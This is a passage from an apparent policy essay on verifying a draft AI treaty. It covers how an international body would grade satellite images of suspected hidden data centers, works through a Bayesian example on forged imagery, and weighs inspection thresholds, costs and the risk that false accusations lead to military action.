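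| Unresolved | The body has only a screenshot, or cloud has blocked every new image | Keep looking |
| Contradicted | Independent images from just before and after the stated date show bare ground | Clear the host state and question the submitting party |

The caption needs a separate grade. The body might confirm that a new hall exists while leaving its purpose unresolved.

Inspection comes last because it is intrusive and the number allowed each year is limited, but only inspectors can establish which chips are inside. Under the draft treaty, the host state would have to admit them within 24 hours of the council's decision. Meanwhile, others could watch the site, and officials from a member state could search vehicles leaving it. A crew might still remove or destroy some equipment in that time, but it could hardly dismantle and remove the substation and cooling towers.

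### A worked case

Suppose a host state has declared two halls and a rival submits a picture that shows a third. The figures here are all assumed. In such disputes, 20% of submitted pictures are forged. A detector flags the picture. It catches 70% of forgeries and wrongly flags 7% of genuine pictures, so it is ten times as likely to flag a forgery as a genuine picture. The body then buys a new picture from an independent supplier, and the new picture also shows the third hall. This would happen 95% of the time if the submission were genuine and 2% of the time if it were forged.

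The table applies these figures to 1,000 similar submissions.

| Evidence so far | Forged | Genuine | Chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The detector flags the picture | 140 | 56 | 71% |
| The new picture also shows the hall | 2.8 | 53.2 | 5% |

The flag raises the odds of forgery from 0.25 to 2.5. The new picture then multiplies those odds by 0.02 / 0.95, which lowers them to about 0.053, or a 5% chance of forgery.

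A body that relied on the detector alone would probably have rejected the submitted picture. The new picture reverses that judgment because it is much stronger evidence than the detector's flag. If the new picture had shown bare ground, the chance that the submitted one was forged would have risen to 98%.

The result also depends on the assumed share of submissions that are forged, and nobody knows what that share would be in practice. If it were half, the same evidence would leave a 17% chance of forgery instead of 5%. The second supplier must also be independent. If the rival's government had enough influence over that supplier that a forged hall would appear in the new picture half the time, the chance of forgery would fall only from 71% to 57%.

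The 5% is the chance that the rival's picture is forged, which is different from the chance that the third hall doesn't exist. A state could submit a fake picture of a real hall, much as the Tehran Times published a fake picture of damage to a base that Iran had in fact hit. Once the body has a trustworthy picture of its own, it can set the rival's picture aside and ask the host state about the hall.

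### Objections to the procedure

The pictures would be affordable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Photographing 1,000 sites a month, each covering 4 square kilometers, would cost $720,000 a year at $15 per square kilometer and $14.4 million at $300. Analysts' salaries and minimum order sizes would add to this, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of a single large data center.

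Delay is a more serious objection. According to the draft treaty, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the amount of computation at which it prohibits training. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would reach it in about 28 hours. If a secret site of that size were already running, a body that waited three weeks for a clear sky would be far too late to stop the first violation. Since large data centers take well over a year to build, the body should do most of its searching while sites are under construction, when it has time to check images carefully. For a site that appears to be finished, it should be willing to seek an inspection on weaker evidence.

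The body would also depend on satellites that belong to a few countries. The limits on Middle East images in 2026 showed that suppliers can withhold images when people need them most. Advance contracts in several countries and a growing archive would reduce this risk but not remove it. The draft treaty would let the United States and China also run their own verification efforts and would give both everything the technical body receives. Smaller members would have no such guarantee, so they have the most to gain from a body that can buy and interpret its own images.

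Intelligence agencies are unlikely to provide an original file and an order record for an image from a secret satellite, because the file could reveal how sharp the satellite's pictures are. Many agencies also share intelligence on the condition that nobody passes it on without permission, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that the United States and China see everything. A simple compromise is to let a state submit only the coordinates and what it believes is there. The body would then order commercial images and judge those. This should work for a hall that is still standing, but not for trucks that visited one afternoon last month. If the only evidence for such a visit is a secret image that the body can't check, it should grade the claim unresolved.

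The hardest objection is about how to weigh false accusations against missed sites. The draft treaty is based on the concern that a hidden project could end in human extinction, which is a reason to act on slight evidence. But an unnecessary inspection could expose the host state's military secrets, and a state that expected constant false alarms might refuse to join.

A rough rule is to inspect when the chance of a real violation is greater than

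*F / (F + M)*

where *F* is the harm of a needless inspection and *M* is the harm of missing a real site. If missing a site is nine times as bad, the body should inspect whenever the chance of a violation is above 10%. These harms are impossible to measure precisely, but the threshold rises with the harm of acting by mistake. If a mistaken airstrike would be as harmful as a missed site, the same rule requires a chance above 50%, and even then it would usually be better to inspect first.

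A low threshold for inspections would encourage people to submit forgeries. The treaty could penalize a state that knowingly submits one, for example by requiring it to pay for the inspection. The treaty should not punish honest mistakes, or activists and whistleblowers would stop sending pictures.

The draft treaty requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for a state to take "protective actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. It calls these actions a last resort and, except in emergencies, expects states to first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the two standards are worded almost identically, and a state could cite a forged image to meet either. A treaty of this kind should state that an image alone can justify an inspection but never an attack.
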